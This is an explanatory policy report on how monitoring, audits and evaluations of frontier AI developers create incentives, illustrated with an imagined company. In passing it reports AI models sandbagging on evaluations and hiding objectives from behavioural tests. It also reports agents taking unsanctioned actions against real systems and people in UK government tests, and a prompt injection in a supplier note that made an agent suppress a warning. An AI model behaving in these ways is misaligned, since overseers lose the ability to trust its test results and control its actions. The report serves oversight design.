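# Mandatory monitoring, audits and evaluations of AI systems: internal and external checks and the incentives each creates

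## What monitoring, audits and evaluations are, and who carries them out

Monitoring, audits and evaluations are ways of checking whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the company that builds it (the developer), is acceptably safe. An evaluation is a test that measures what a system can do or tends to do, with or without a pass mark. An audit examines a system or organisation to determine whether it meets a stated standard. Monitoring is continuous or repeated observation of a system or company in operation, through logs, alerts and incident reports. A check is internal if the developer's own staff carry it out, and external if it is done by outsiders, whether from a private firm, a non-profit or a government body. Developers carry out many checks voluntarily. A mandate is a legal duty to carry out or undergo a check, with a penalty for non-compliance.

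Everyday usage is looser than the definitions above. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey of the field for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-rights non-profit, found that people use "auditing", "evaluation", "impact assessment" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points) interchangeably. As Bogen explains in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, legislators who require an "audit" or "red-teaming" can therefore get a box-ticking exercise that gives false confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, uses definitions close to those above, but reserves the phrase "frontier AI auditing" for work by outsiders with deep access to confidential information. In this report, a company's own audit department also performs audits.

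### One developer, three checks

Suppose a company called Dunmore is about to release a chatbot. Dunmore is a frontier developer, meaning it builds general-purpose models that are among the most capable in the world. It has published a safety policy, which lists the dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve real companies had published such a policy by May 2025 (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*).

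Before releasing its chatbot, Dunmore runs an evaluation to find out whether the model has knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. Testers ask it expert-level biology questions and compare its answers with those of trained biologists. They would rather test a version without safeguards, since a model that declines to answer reveals little about what it knows. The evaluation produces a measurement, but someone still has to decide how high a score is too high. Bogen recommends that evaluators settle this before they run the test. Otherwise Dunmore's managers could look at the score first and then decide that it is acceptable. A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour testers draw out of a model is only a lower bound on the harm it could do. The testers may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may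 have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Once a year, an auditor checks whether Dunmore has followed its policy. Suppose the policy requires Dunmore to run the biology test before every release, have a named executive sign off on the result, and hold back any model that scores above the mark. Homewood and colleagues describe how such an audit could work. The auditor turns the policy into a list of controls, each specific enough to check, and looks for evidence on each one. Organisation charts and published documents show how the company intends to govern itself, and internal reports show how it has turned those intentions into procedures. The auditor can inspect the technical side directly through the codebase and monitoring tools, and interview staff to find out whether people follow the procedures. An interview might reveal, for instance, that the executive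 signed the launch approval on file a week after the launch.

The audit concludes either that Dunmore complied with its policy or that it did not. Dunmore could pass and still have a dangerous chatbot, because a company can fully comply with a weak policy. Homewood and colleagues separate compliance (whether the company followed its policy) from adequacy (whether the policy is good enough). They also prefer to call a voluntary check of this kind a "review" and to reserve "audit" for checks required by law. That distinction is useful in accounting, but most writers on AI ignore it, and this report uses "audit" for both.

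Calling an assessment an audit guarantees little about how it was done. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, set three conditions for an audit: an independent auditor, systematic use of a standard, and system-level examination of system-level risks. The audits it reviewed met the third condition, which was also a criterion for including them, but fell short on the other two. More than two-thirds of them divided responsibility among several parties, and their criteria varied widely. The review concluded that they were closer to evaluations than to audits, and that the two "are not equivalent".

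From the day of release, Dunmore's staff also watch how people use the chatbot. Software scans the logs and raises an alert when a conversation looks like an attempt to plan a cyberattack or make a weapon. A staff member reads the flagged conversation and may close the account or report an incident. Some misuse is visible only at this stage. No test of the model on its own before release will catch a person who breaks a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts.

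Monitoring also matters because AI systems keep changing. Dunmore will update its model, add tools to it and adjust its safeguards, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose matching the frequency of each check to the speed of change: an in-depth review of governance and safety culture once or twice a year, a new review after each model release or serious incident, and automated monitoring for anything that changes daily. When they wrote in January 2026, outsiders were doing very little automated monitoring. External assessments examined a system at a single point in time, and developers often changed the system afterwards without having it reassessed.

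Results from one check can inform another. Dunmore's auditor, for example, will want the biology scores and the misuse logs as evidence. All three checks can help establish whether a developer's claims are true, which is why they are grouped as forms of verification.

### Who does the checking

Four kinds of checker could do any of this work for Dunmore.

**The developer's own staff.** Large companies often arrange their internal checks in what Bogen describes as "three lines of defense". At Dunmore, the engineers who build the chatbot would manage its risks day to day, a risk or compliance team would set rules and oversee them, and an in-house audit team would examine whether the arrangement works. These staff see everything early, including unannounced products, and colleagues talk to them candidly, but they need the company's budget and permission. Bogen cites research finding that companies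 often fail to act on bad results from their own evaluations, and notes that they may be tempted to pick the test most likely to make them look good. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, add that outsiders give internal audits little credit, partly because companies rarely share the results. Brundage and colleagues think even an in-house audit team with some autonomy is not independent enough to reassure the public.

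**A developer can hire an outside firm.** Homewood and colleagues list candidates including the big accounting firms, law firms, security testers and specialist evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist field has only a few hundred full-time staff, counting government institutes. They found that assessors rarely had more than a few weeks to do their work and sometimes had only days. They roughly estimate that even the lightest audit they propose would cost $300,000 to $600,000. METR has warned against treating its evaluation work with leading developers as meaningful oversight.

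**A verifier that the state licenses or assigns.** In the European Union, member states designate private organisations, known as notified bodies, to assess certain products before sale. Verma and colleagues explain that for some high-risk AI systems, a notified body examines the technical documentation and risk management and may test the system. A similar idea in the American debate is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a state approves or licenses to check AI developers or their systems. A state that only licenses verifiers can let Dunmore choose among them, whereas a state that assigns verifiers chooses one for Dunmore.

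Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire and keep enough experts to do most of the work, and prefer private auditors under public supervision. They may well be right about the hiring, though several of them work for organisations that would supply the audits. Government testers are not necessarily independent of developers either. Bogen rated the US body's 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as only moderately independent, because they relied on a contract with unpublished terms.

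Journalists and academics also examine AI systems without being commissioned to. For example, the news organisation ProPublica found racial bias in COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending. Such investigators have no paying client to please, but they can usually see only what the public can see.

### Four questions behind "internal" and "external"

An external check is carried out by people outside the company. They may be independent of it in some ways but not others, depending on who selects them, who pays them and who receives their findings. Writers on auditing often sort checks into first-party (the company examines itself), second-party (the examiner has a contract with the company) and third-party (the examiner is more independent than that). Bogen considers the line between second and third party too blurred to be very useful. She would look instead at how much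 control the company has over the scope of the examination and over disclosure, and at whether the examiner hopes for more business from the company.

External audits vary in how independent they are of the company being examined. HireVue and pymetrics, which both sell hiring software, each paid outsiders to examine their products. HireVue, whose software scores job applicants' video interviews, hired an auditing company called ORCAA. HireVue published the resulting report, but readers had to accept a legal agreement to see it, and the report did not disclose how far HireVue had influenced the wording. Pymetrics paid academic researchers through a research grant to their university, before they delivered any results. The researchers made the contract, audit protocol and budget public, and the contract barred pymetrics from editing or limiting the findings except to protect proprietary information.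 The pymetrics researchers had far more freedom to report what they found, but other scholars still criticised them for an apparent conflict of interest.

A company can also hire an auditor without having sole control over the choice. In 2022 Meta settled a US government case over discriminatory housing advertisements and agreed to engage an outside reviewer to verify its compliance reports every quarter. Meta could propose the reviewer, but the government had to consent and could ask the court to choose someone else if it objected. If Meta had chosen the reviewer alone, this would have been an auditee-pays arrangement, an external audit in which the audited company (the auditee) both selects and pays the auditor.

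The obvious safeguard on payment is a fee that does not depend on the audit's result. Brundage and colleagues consider this necessary but not sufficient, since an auditor may still soften a finding to win next year's contract. Accountants also limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client, typically to 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees. A firm that audits only frontier AI developers would struggle to stay under that limit because there are so few such developers.

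Homewood and colleagues set out a range of options for disclosing the results of a review. The company can disclose nothing, announce only that a review took place, publish a summary, or release a detailed report with the follow-up actions. It can also give different readers different versions, so that Dunmore's board sees everything and the public sees an edited text. If only Dunmore receives a bad finding, nobody else can act on it.

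Even with good answers to all four questions, an auditor would still depend on the developer for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) gathers research showing that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who test models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. The tools and records used in a check can also compromise it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grades of independence for audits and gives a grade of zero to a case in which independent testers run the auditee's own family of models and the operator can still rewrite the logs.

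### What a mandate adds to a promise

Companies can promise these checks without a law requiring them. In its safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it had kept its main procedural commitments. That is close to the yearly audit in the Dunmore example. But the policy also let Anthropic's board approve changes to it, so the company could withdraw the promise the same way it had made it.

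A mandate takes that option away. If a legislature required Dunmore's yearly audit, the company could not cancel it or keep moving the deadline. The law would also name a recipient, such as a regulator, who would notice if no report arrived, and set a penalty, perhaps a fine, for skipping the audit. But a law can require Dunmore to undergo an audit and still leave it free to ignore the result, which is why Bogen wants the consequences of a bad finding settled beforehand.

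A government can order a company to check itself without involving outsiders. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on evaluation and verification from jurisdictions other than the largest AI powers. Ninety provided for self-assessment and thirty for assessment by an independent third party, with some offering a choice. Governments had mostly borrowed the independent checks from older fields such as financial supervision and data protection.

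These distinctions became pressing at the end of 2026. Illinois has legislated for outside auditors hired by the developer, and on 3 December six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed under a White House accord to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding", and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that it carries no penalty for missing the deadline. The auditors are to "monitor model safety", a phrase quoted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) that could mean an audit, monitoring or both.

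## The argument that all three are forms of verification

The argument for grouping monitoring, audits and evaluations together starts from the fact that a developer has trained its model, run the tests and kept the logs, while the public sees only the finished product. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, calls this a "perennial information problem". An auditor has to obtain information that the auditee controls, and then check the auditee's claims about it.

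Developers also have reason to make their models sound safer than they are, since a company that can call its model safe can sell it sooner. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which argues for outside oversight of AI, describes companies that design their evaluations to confirm that a product is ready to launch rather than to find failures. Brundage and colleagues describe similar pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. The resulting safety report could leave readers too confident even if every sentence in it were accurate.

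On this argument, monitoring, audits and evaluations belong together because all three are ways to check whether a developer's claims are true. Each supplies evidence to outsiders who cannot take those claims on trust. But the evidence from any of them protects people only if someone gathers it competently, reports it honestly and acts on it.

### From claim to consequence

A check needs five parts to be useful: a claim by the developer, evidence that a checker gathers about the claim, a finding on whether the evidence supports it, a report of that finding to someone with the power to respond, and a consequence, which is whatever that person does next. Dunmore, the imaginary developer with a chatbot to release, can illustrate each measure.

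**An evaluation.** Dunmore claims that its chatbot cannot meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. The chatbot's answers in the biology test are the evidence, and the finding is that the chatbot scored above the limit Dunmore had set. The testers report this to the executive who approves launches, and she holds the model back. The chain would have broken if the testers had left out the hardest questions, if managers had raised the limit after seeing the score, or if the executive had launched the model anyway.

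An audit checks Dunmore's claim that it followed its safety policy for every release this year. The auditor finds that the executive signed the launch approval a week late and reports the breach to Dunmore's board and to a regulator, which fines the company. If the report had gone only to the executive, it might have gone no further.

**Monitoring.** Dunmore claims that its safeguards keep people from using the chatbot to plan cyberattacks. Software flags a cluster of conversations, and a staff member concludes that one person has used several accounts to obtain working attack code. Dunmore files an incident report, closes the accounts and repairs the safeguard. Many companies never gather this evidence. According to a survey cited in *The Watchtower Imperative*, fewer than half of organisations actively monitor the AI systems they use for accuracy, drift and misuse, and 9 per cent of small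 firms do.

Stein and colleagues divide any audit into developing it, collecting evidence and judging that evidence, which ends with the finding. Their recommendations cover what happens next: regulators should connect audit results to enforcement, and developers should commit in advance to what they will do about particular results.

Governments have done much more to set up checks on AI systems than to enforce the results. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that almost every evaluation body in its sample lacked the power to act on its findings. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it examined were legally binding, and it found no jurisdiction outside the EU that legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Where penalties do exist, they deter developers only if detection is likely enough and the penalty large enough to outweigh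 the gain from breaking the rules.

### How different writers draw the family

The idea of grouping these activities together is several years old. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) set out ways to make developers' claims verifiable, including third-party audits, red-teaming, bounties for people who report flaws, and the sharing of information about incidents. Later writers have mostly kept this grouping but disagreed about what to call it.

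Stein and colleagues define "auditing" broadly to include evaluations, scrutiny, inspections and monitoring. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for better reporting of test results, uses "audit" more narrowly to mean a formal evaluation of a model by an organisation, so the evaluation is the test inside the audit. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) also puts testing inside auditing, and treats the audit as a layer that uses evidence from daily operations to check a company's claims about how it governs its systems.

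Brundage and colleagues would not call every evaluation a form of verification. They define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or company. They group the two under "assessment", which can mean either or both. A frontier AI audit does both, because the auditor verifies the developer's claims and also evaluates its practices against outside standards. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, took a similar view. In its *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), outside evaluators can verify claims, measure a system against external benchmarks, or do both. The claims they verify can include the developer's own assessments.

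Even the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body made up of leading developers, accepts part of the argument. It agrees that outside assessments can confirm safety claims, though only "in appropriate contexts".

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, rests on similar reasoning. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies design their own risk management under the law and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies have the power to verify what the companies say. The paper argues that the law is not enough as it stands, and that California should strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives adequate information about serious incidents.

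Miles Brundage argues in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that governing frontier AI requires standards that define what is safe enough, incentives to meet them, and evidence that companies are doing so. Verification has a more modest place in this scheme, with outside assessment as one source of evidence alongside company disclosure and whistleblower protection. Whistleblowers also help verify what companies do, though they fall outside the three categories of monitoring, audits and evaluations. When they are strongly protected, silence is some evidence that no flagrant breach has occurred, since an employee who knew of one would probably have reported it. A perfect audit would give a regulator excellent evidence, but it could not determine how safe is safe enough or give the company a reason to meet that standard.

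### AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion but deserve very different levels of confidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor checks more directly and takes less on trust.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
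| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, through a programming interface and with some safety filters switched off; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff. Usually takes weeks. | Most of what the company states, including that its practice matches its documents | Feasible, with a few early examples |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions and computing use; interviews across departments. Takes months. | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
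| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine any process or decision. Lasts years. | That the monitoring works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records across the company's infrastructure, checks on the hardware, and unannounced inspections by several separate teams. Continuous. | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

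An AAL-1 auditor would probably miss Dunmore's late signature and accept the approval on file, because auditors at that level cannot detect gaps between documents and practice. An AAL-2 auditor would compare the release records with accounts from several departments, and would have a good chance of catching the late signature. If Dunmore had also trained a second model in secret, the AAL-2 auditor would probably miss that. An AAL-3 auditor could account for the company's use of computing power, which should expose any large hidden training run. AAL-4 is for auditees that will cheat wherever they can, and its intended uses include verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

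When they wrote, the authors considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Their target dates for both assumed that large investments would begin soon. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits, but conceded that some other professions would not call work at that level an audit. Their very rough guess was that AAL-2 would cost $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

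The limits of the lower levels are a problem for the verification argument, which assumes that a developer has a reason to slant its claims. At AAL-1, an auditor can find honest mistakes and glaring gaps but not deliberate concealment. AAL-2 is considerably better, because an auditor who reruns a sample of the company's tests can discover that it published only the flattering results, though the auditor would still miss sophisticated fraud.

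The levels do offer a good reason to use the measures together. An auditor can draw a wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about one component, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. Dunmore's public chatbot might be well controlled while an internal version with wider permissions goes unexamined. A thief might copy the model and run it without the safeguards the auditor tested. The chatbot might also change after the test. To rule out such errors, the auditor needs to evaluate several systems, examine how the company makes decisions, and monitor whether earlier findings still hold. That is why continuous monitoring is a small part of AAL-2 and central to AAL-3.

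Readers of an audit also take something on trust, because they often cannot see the evidence. In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck, who works at the AI safety research group Redwood, calls turning private evidence into a shareable conclusion "evidence-laundering", though he says he means no criticism by it. He also describes the difficulty of grading a company that withholds information. If assessors make their best guess, a company with something bad to hide benefits from hiding it, but if they assume the worst, the company can dismiss the grade as ignorant. AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on safety, at first marked Google down on security because it had disclosed little, and some staff at Google DeepMind thought the scores less credible as a result. Brundage and colleagues would still have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company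 refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. That seems the better rule for a mandatory audit, because the company has had a formal chance to provide the information.

### Where the measures do not fit

Some evaluations uncover dangers that nobody had made any claims about. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real systems and people during tests meant to measure their capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

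A defender of the grouping can reply that a developer who releases a product implicitly claims it is acceptably safe, so any danger the testers find counts against that claim. This saves the definition, but almost any research on a model would then count as verification, and the word would no longer help anyone decide what to test. Also, if checkers test only what developers have claimed, developers can avoid scrutiny by claiming little. Bogen points out that a search for unforeseen harms needs a broad range of testers with freedom to explore, whereas a test of a known safeguard may go better with specialists and a fixed protocol. A law that requires only the second kind of test would leave out the search for unforeseen harms.

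Monitoring fits badly for a different reason. It can prevent harm as well as detect it. When Dunmore's software blocks a dangerous conversation, it acts as a safeguard, and someone needs to check whether it works. Outsiders have begun to do this. Buck's list of assessments includes an exercise in which David Rein attacked Anthropic's monitors to look for weaknesses. If a law treats all monitoring as verification, it could let a company present its own safeguard as the check on its safeguards.

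Audits have the opposite problem, since an auditor cannot begin without a standard. Brundage and colleagues admit that no widely accepted criteria for frontier AI are yet detailed enough to audit against. The developer's own policy can serve as the standard, but then the developer sets the criteria it is judged by. For instance, the outside reviews that Anthropic promised were to cover only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

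There are also claims that no test of behaviour can settle. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that testers can show that a model has a capability or measure its bias. They deny that testers can show a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals its objective during the test produces the same record as one that never had any, so more tests of the same kind do not help.

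Evidence from inside a model might show whether it is being deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment with linear probes, simple statistical tools that read a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. But probes require access to the model's internals, which current laws do not give outside verifiers. Seth and Sankarapu also compared the evidence that 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments appear to rely on with the access outsiders usually get. They rated SB 53 among the worst mismatches, though the ratings depend partly on their judgement of what evidence each text relies on. A company could, as they acknowledge, comply fully with SB 53 by filing the right documents, without making its underlying claims any easier for an outsider to check.

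### Whether a law can mandate "an audit"

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) share Bogen's complaint that "audit" covers too much. In *AI auditing*, they called the practical state of the field "muddled and imprecise". On this view, a legislature that requires an audit still has to decide what the audit must involve.

Buck takes the complaint further and cites *Frontier AI Auditing* as an example of the problem. He separates generating facts, for instance by attacking a security system to test it, from analysing evidence that others have produced. He suspects the two take very different skills, and sees little benefit in having the people who break into systems work for the organisation that judges the company's overall risk. By his classification, METR generates facts when it tests for dangerous capabilities, but was analysing evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report.

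The reply is that established professions combine such work. Financial auditors verify the figures in a company's accounts and examine the internal controls that produced them. Brundage and colleagues would have a lead auditor take responsibility for the conclusion and bring in specialists for biology or security. They would also allow separate contracts for security testing, provided the lead auditor sees the results. This is close to what Buck wants, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears.

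Brundage and colleagues also do not want a single kind of audit. They warn that one "undifferentiated notion" would leave audits too weak where the stakes are highest and too burdensome where a lighter check would do. *Auditing of AI* (2024) adds that some vagueness is inevitable in a young field that draws on several disciplines. This is a fair comment on scholarship, but it doesn't help a company work out whether it has broken the law. The complaint about vagueness is right about statutes that require an "audit" without defining it, but it does not show that the three activities should fall under separate laws.

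### What a legislator gains and loses

A legislator who considers the measures together can see what is missing from the overall system of verification. One statute can give checkers access to models and records, protect them from retaliation, and name the official who receives their findings. It can also link the measures by letting auditors read the monitoring logs and requiring a new evaluation after a serious incident. Separate laws could achieve the same, but they might leave a gap that nobody is responsible for closing.

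The loss comes when companies can choose among the measures. If a statute requires only "third-party verification", either three weeks of testing through a programming interface or a multi-year inspection with full access would satisfy it, and most companies would choose the three weeks of testing. Developers' voluntary promises already differ this much. The frameworks review found that the Emirati company G42 had promised yearly external audits of its compliance with its whole framework, while OpenAI had promised outside checks of its security controls and safeguards but no audit of whether it followed its framework.

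Precise drafting reduces this risk but can make an audit too narrow, so that an auditor answers the question rigorously and misses the harm that led legislators to act. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that New York City scoped its 2021 audit law for hiring software too narrowly to change employers' behavior much.

A legislator can keep most of the benefit by writing the chain into each duty. For Dunmore, the law could require an outside auditor to confirm every year, at AAL-2, that the company had run its biology test before each release and obeyed the result. The auditor would send the findings to the regulator, and Dunmore could not release another model until it had corrected any breach. The law would also need separate duties to let outside testers search for dangers that Dunmore had not thought of and to keep the misuse monitoring running between audits,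 because Dunmore could pass the yearly audit without doing either.

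## How internal and external checks change a developer's incentives

A yearly audit changes Dunmore's behaviour only if breaking the rules would cost the company more than keeping them. Economists usually analyse this with a model that began as a theory of crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders can have the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits.

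Suppose Dunmore could launch its chatbot two weeks early by skipping the biology test that its safety policy requires. For a company that cares only about money, skipping the test does not pay when

d × r × s × F > the gain from skipping it

Here d is the chance that the checker finds the lapse, r is the chance that a checker who has found it reports it to someone with the power to respond, s is the chance that a sanction follows the report, and F is the size of the penalty, which can include lost customers as well as a fine. The expected penalty is the product of these four terms. If any of them is zero, the expected penalty is zero, so even an excellent auditor deters nobody if the regulator who reads the report has no power to act on it.

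### Four checks with invented numbers

The table compares four arrangements using invented numbers. It holds s at 0.5 and F at 100 throughout, so only the checker changes.

| Who checks | d | r | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 |
| An independent outsider | 0.4 | 0.9 | 18 |
| An outside auditor who fears losing the client | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6 |
| An outside auditor who can read the internal team's records | 0.8 | 0.9 | 36 |

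Suppose the early launch is worth 10 to Dunmore. Its own staff would probably notice a skipped test, because they know the release schedule and can see the test records. But they report only one skipped test in five to anyone who could punish Dunmore, so the expected penalty is 8 and Dunmore skips the test. The independent outsider finds skipped tests half as often but still deters Dunmore, because it reports nearly everything it finds. If the outsider fears losing Dunmore's business, as pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had reason to, the expected penalty is even lower than with Dunmore's own staff. An outsider who can read the staff's records would deter Dunmore even if the early launch were worth 30, because it knows what the staff know and is free to report it.

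The ranking of the first two rows would reverse if Dunmore's staff reported more than 45 per cent of the lapses they found. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* also separates finding a fault from reporting it, and assumes reporting rates of 60 per cent for an internal team, 90 per cent for a firm that the auditee pays, and 100 per cent for an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays. At 60 per cent, the internal check in the first row would produce an expected penalty of 24, more than the outsider's. These rates are assumptions too, and nobody appears to have measured them at an AI developer. The case for external checks therefore rests partly on a guess about how candid employees are. The fourth row ranks first under either set of figures.

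Outside auditors can also lose their advantage if they use poor tools. The same paper models audits of an AI agent that checks a company's purchases. In one case, a hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent suppress a warning. An outside firm whose auditing software runs on the same family of AI models as the agent would find and report 8.9 per cent of such faults, because a trick that works on the agent would tend to work on the software too. An internal team with separate tools and tamper-evident records would find and report 51.6 per cent. Both figures are illustrative rather than measured, since they follow from the paper's assumptions about how often similar systems fail together.

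### Why a bigger fine may not help

A government could try to make up for weak checking by raising the fine, F. Checks cost money and fines cost the state little, so Becker's model seems to favour rare checks and heavy fines. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, build on that argument but cap the fine, and suggest the cap could be everything the offender owns. The cap matters for frontier AI because a model that helped someone carry out a mass-casualty attack could do more damage than its developer could pay for.

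Heavier fines can also lead inspectors to check less often. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes this effect, which game theorists call the "paradox of penalties" and which arises when an inspector is free to decide how often to check. Suppose a lapse is worth 10 to Dunmore, the fine is 100, and a check always finds a lapse. Dunmore gains by lapsing whenever the chance of a check is below 10 per cent. Each check costs the inspector 1 and each lapse caught is worth 5 to it, so checking is worthwhile only if Dunmore lapses more than 20 per cent of the time. They settle where the inspector checks 10 per cent of the time and Dunmore lapses 20 per cent of the time. If the government doubles the fine to 200, the inspector checks only 5 per cent of the time, and Dunmore lapses as often as before.

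In this model, the government can reduce lapses by making checks cheaper for the inspector or by making successful checks more valuable to it. In the model in *Both eyes open* (2023), however, bounties fail to keep private regulators vigilant, because companies behave well when they know a good regulator is watching. A simpler solution is for the law to fix the number of checks, so that the inspector can't cut back when fines go up. The inspector can still do each check carelessly, which is harder for a law to prevent.

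Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe that changing the chance of conviction affects offending more than changing the punishment. This does not follow from the formula, since doubling d and doubling F have the same effect on the expected penalty. But F has a ceiling, and an inspector may respond to its size, so a legislator has reason to work on d and r first.

### How often the checker looks

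Suppose Dunmore switches off its misuse monitoring for 30 days to save money. An auditor who visits on one random day of the year has about an 8 per cent chance (30 in 365) of arriving during the lapse. With twelve independent random visits, the chance that at least one falls during the lapse is 1 − (335/365)¹², or about 64 per cent. If an auditor who visits during the lapse always notices it, that is also the chance of catching it. If the auditor notices only 40 per cent of the time, the chance of catching it in twelve visits falls to about 33 per cent.

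The visits have to be unpredictable. If Dunmore knows the dates, it can turn the monitoring back on the night before, and twelve visits may catch nothing.

More frequent checks help less with a fault that lasts for years. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects eight of a company's twenty controls and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80 per cent of the time. The auditor has a 32 per cent chance of catching any given deficiency in one audit, and about 69 per cent over three yearly audits if nobody repairs it. An auditor who inspected all twenty controls would have an 80 per cent chance in the first year. The paper, which discusses India's requirement for yearly data-protection audits, concludes that the detection rate of each audit matters more than the time between audits.

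That conclusion applies better to a missing control than to a month of skipped monitoring. Frontier developers also change quickly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major model releases come roughly every 110 days, so about three would pass between yearly audits. Good records reduce the problem, because an auditor who visits in December can check March's logs for gaps. The visit then covers the whole year, provided that Dunmore could not have rewritten the logs.

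### When a company does better not to look

Many mandates rely on the developer to check itself and report what it finds. If a regulator then fines the company in full for every fault it reports, the fines grow as its staff search harder, and the company would do better not to search at all.

Kaplow and Shavell solved an easier version of this problem, in which the offender already knows about the offence. They would let anyone who reports their own violation pay a guaranteed fine equal to, or slightly below, the penalty they would otherwise expect. Under the independent outsider in the table, Dunmore faces an 18 per cent chance of paying 100, so the regulator can offer it a fine of 18 for reporting itself. Skipping the test becomes no more attractive, since the expected cost is 18 either way, but the regulator no longer has to investigate companies that confess. It may also hear about the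 lapse in time to limit the damage.

The discount for confessing can be too large or too small. If the regulator charged only 5 for a confession, Dunmore could skip the test, gain 10, confess and still come out ahead. If it charged 50, Dunmore would keep quiet. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small to persuade people to come forward. Self-reporting can make external checks cheaper, but the scheme still needs a credible external check, because Dunmore accepts the charge of 18 only to avoid the risk of paying 100.

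AI developers often face the harder version, in which the company does not know what is wrong until it looks. Dunmore has to test its chatbot to find out whether it would help someone build a weapon. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, studied this problem in pollution control. In one of their examples, the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its Colorado brewery and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors told the state, which then sought more than $1 million in fines for emissions it would never otherwise have known about.

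An investigation also makes a company easier to catch, because it leaves documents that a court can demand and employees who know enough to blow the whistle. In a numerical example, Pfaff and Sanchirico suppose that a regulator discovers 30 per cent of the violations a company has investigated and 15 per cent of those it has not. At those rates, Dunmore might face a fine of 100 for an undiscovered fault in its chatbot that will do 30 worth of harm and would cost 20 to repair. Once Dunmore knows about the fault, it will repair it, because 20 is less than the expected fine of 30. But as long as Dunmore doesn't know, its expected fine is only 15. That is less than the cost of the search and the repair, so Dunmore does not investigate, and the public suffers 30 worth of harm that a repair costing 20 would have prevented.

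If the repair would cost 50, Dunmore has even less reason to look for the fault. Dunmore would not repair it either way, so finding it would only double the expected fine.

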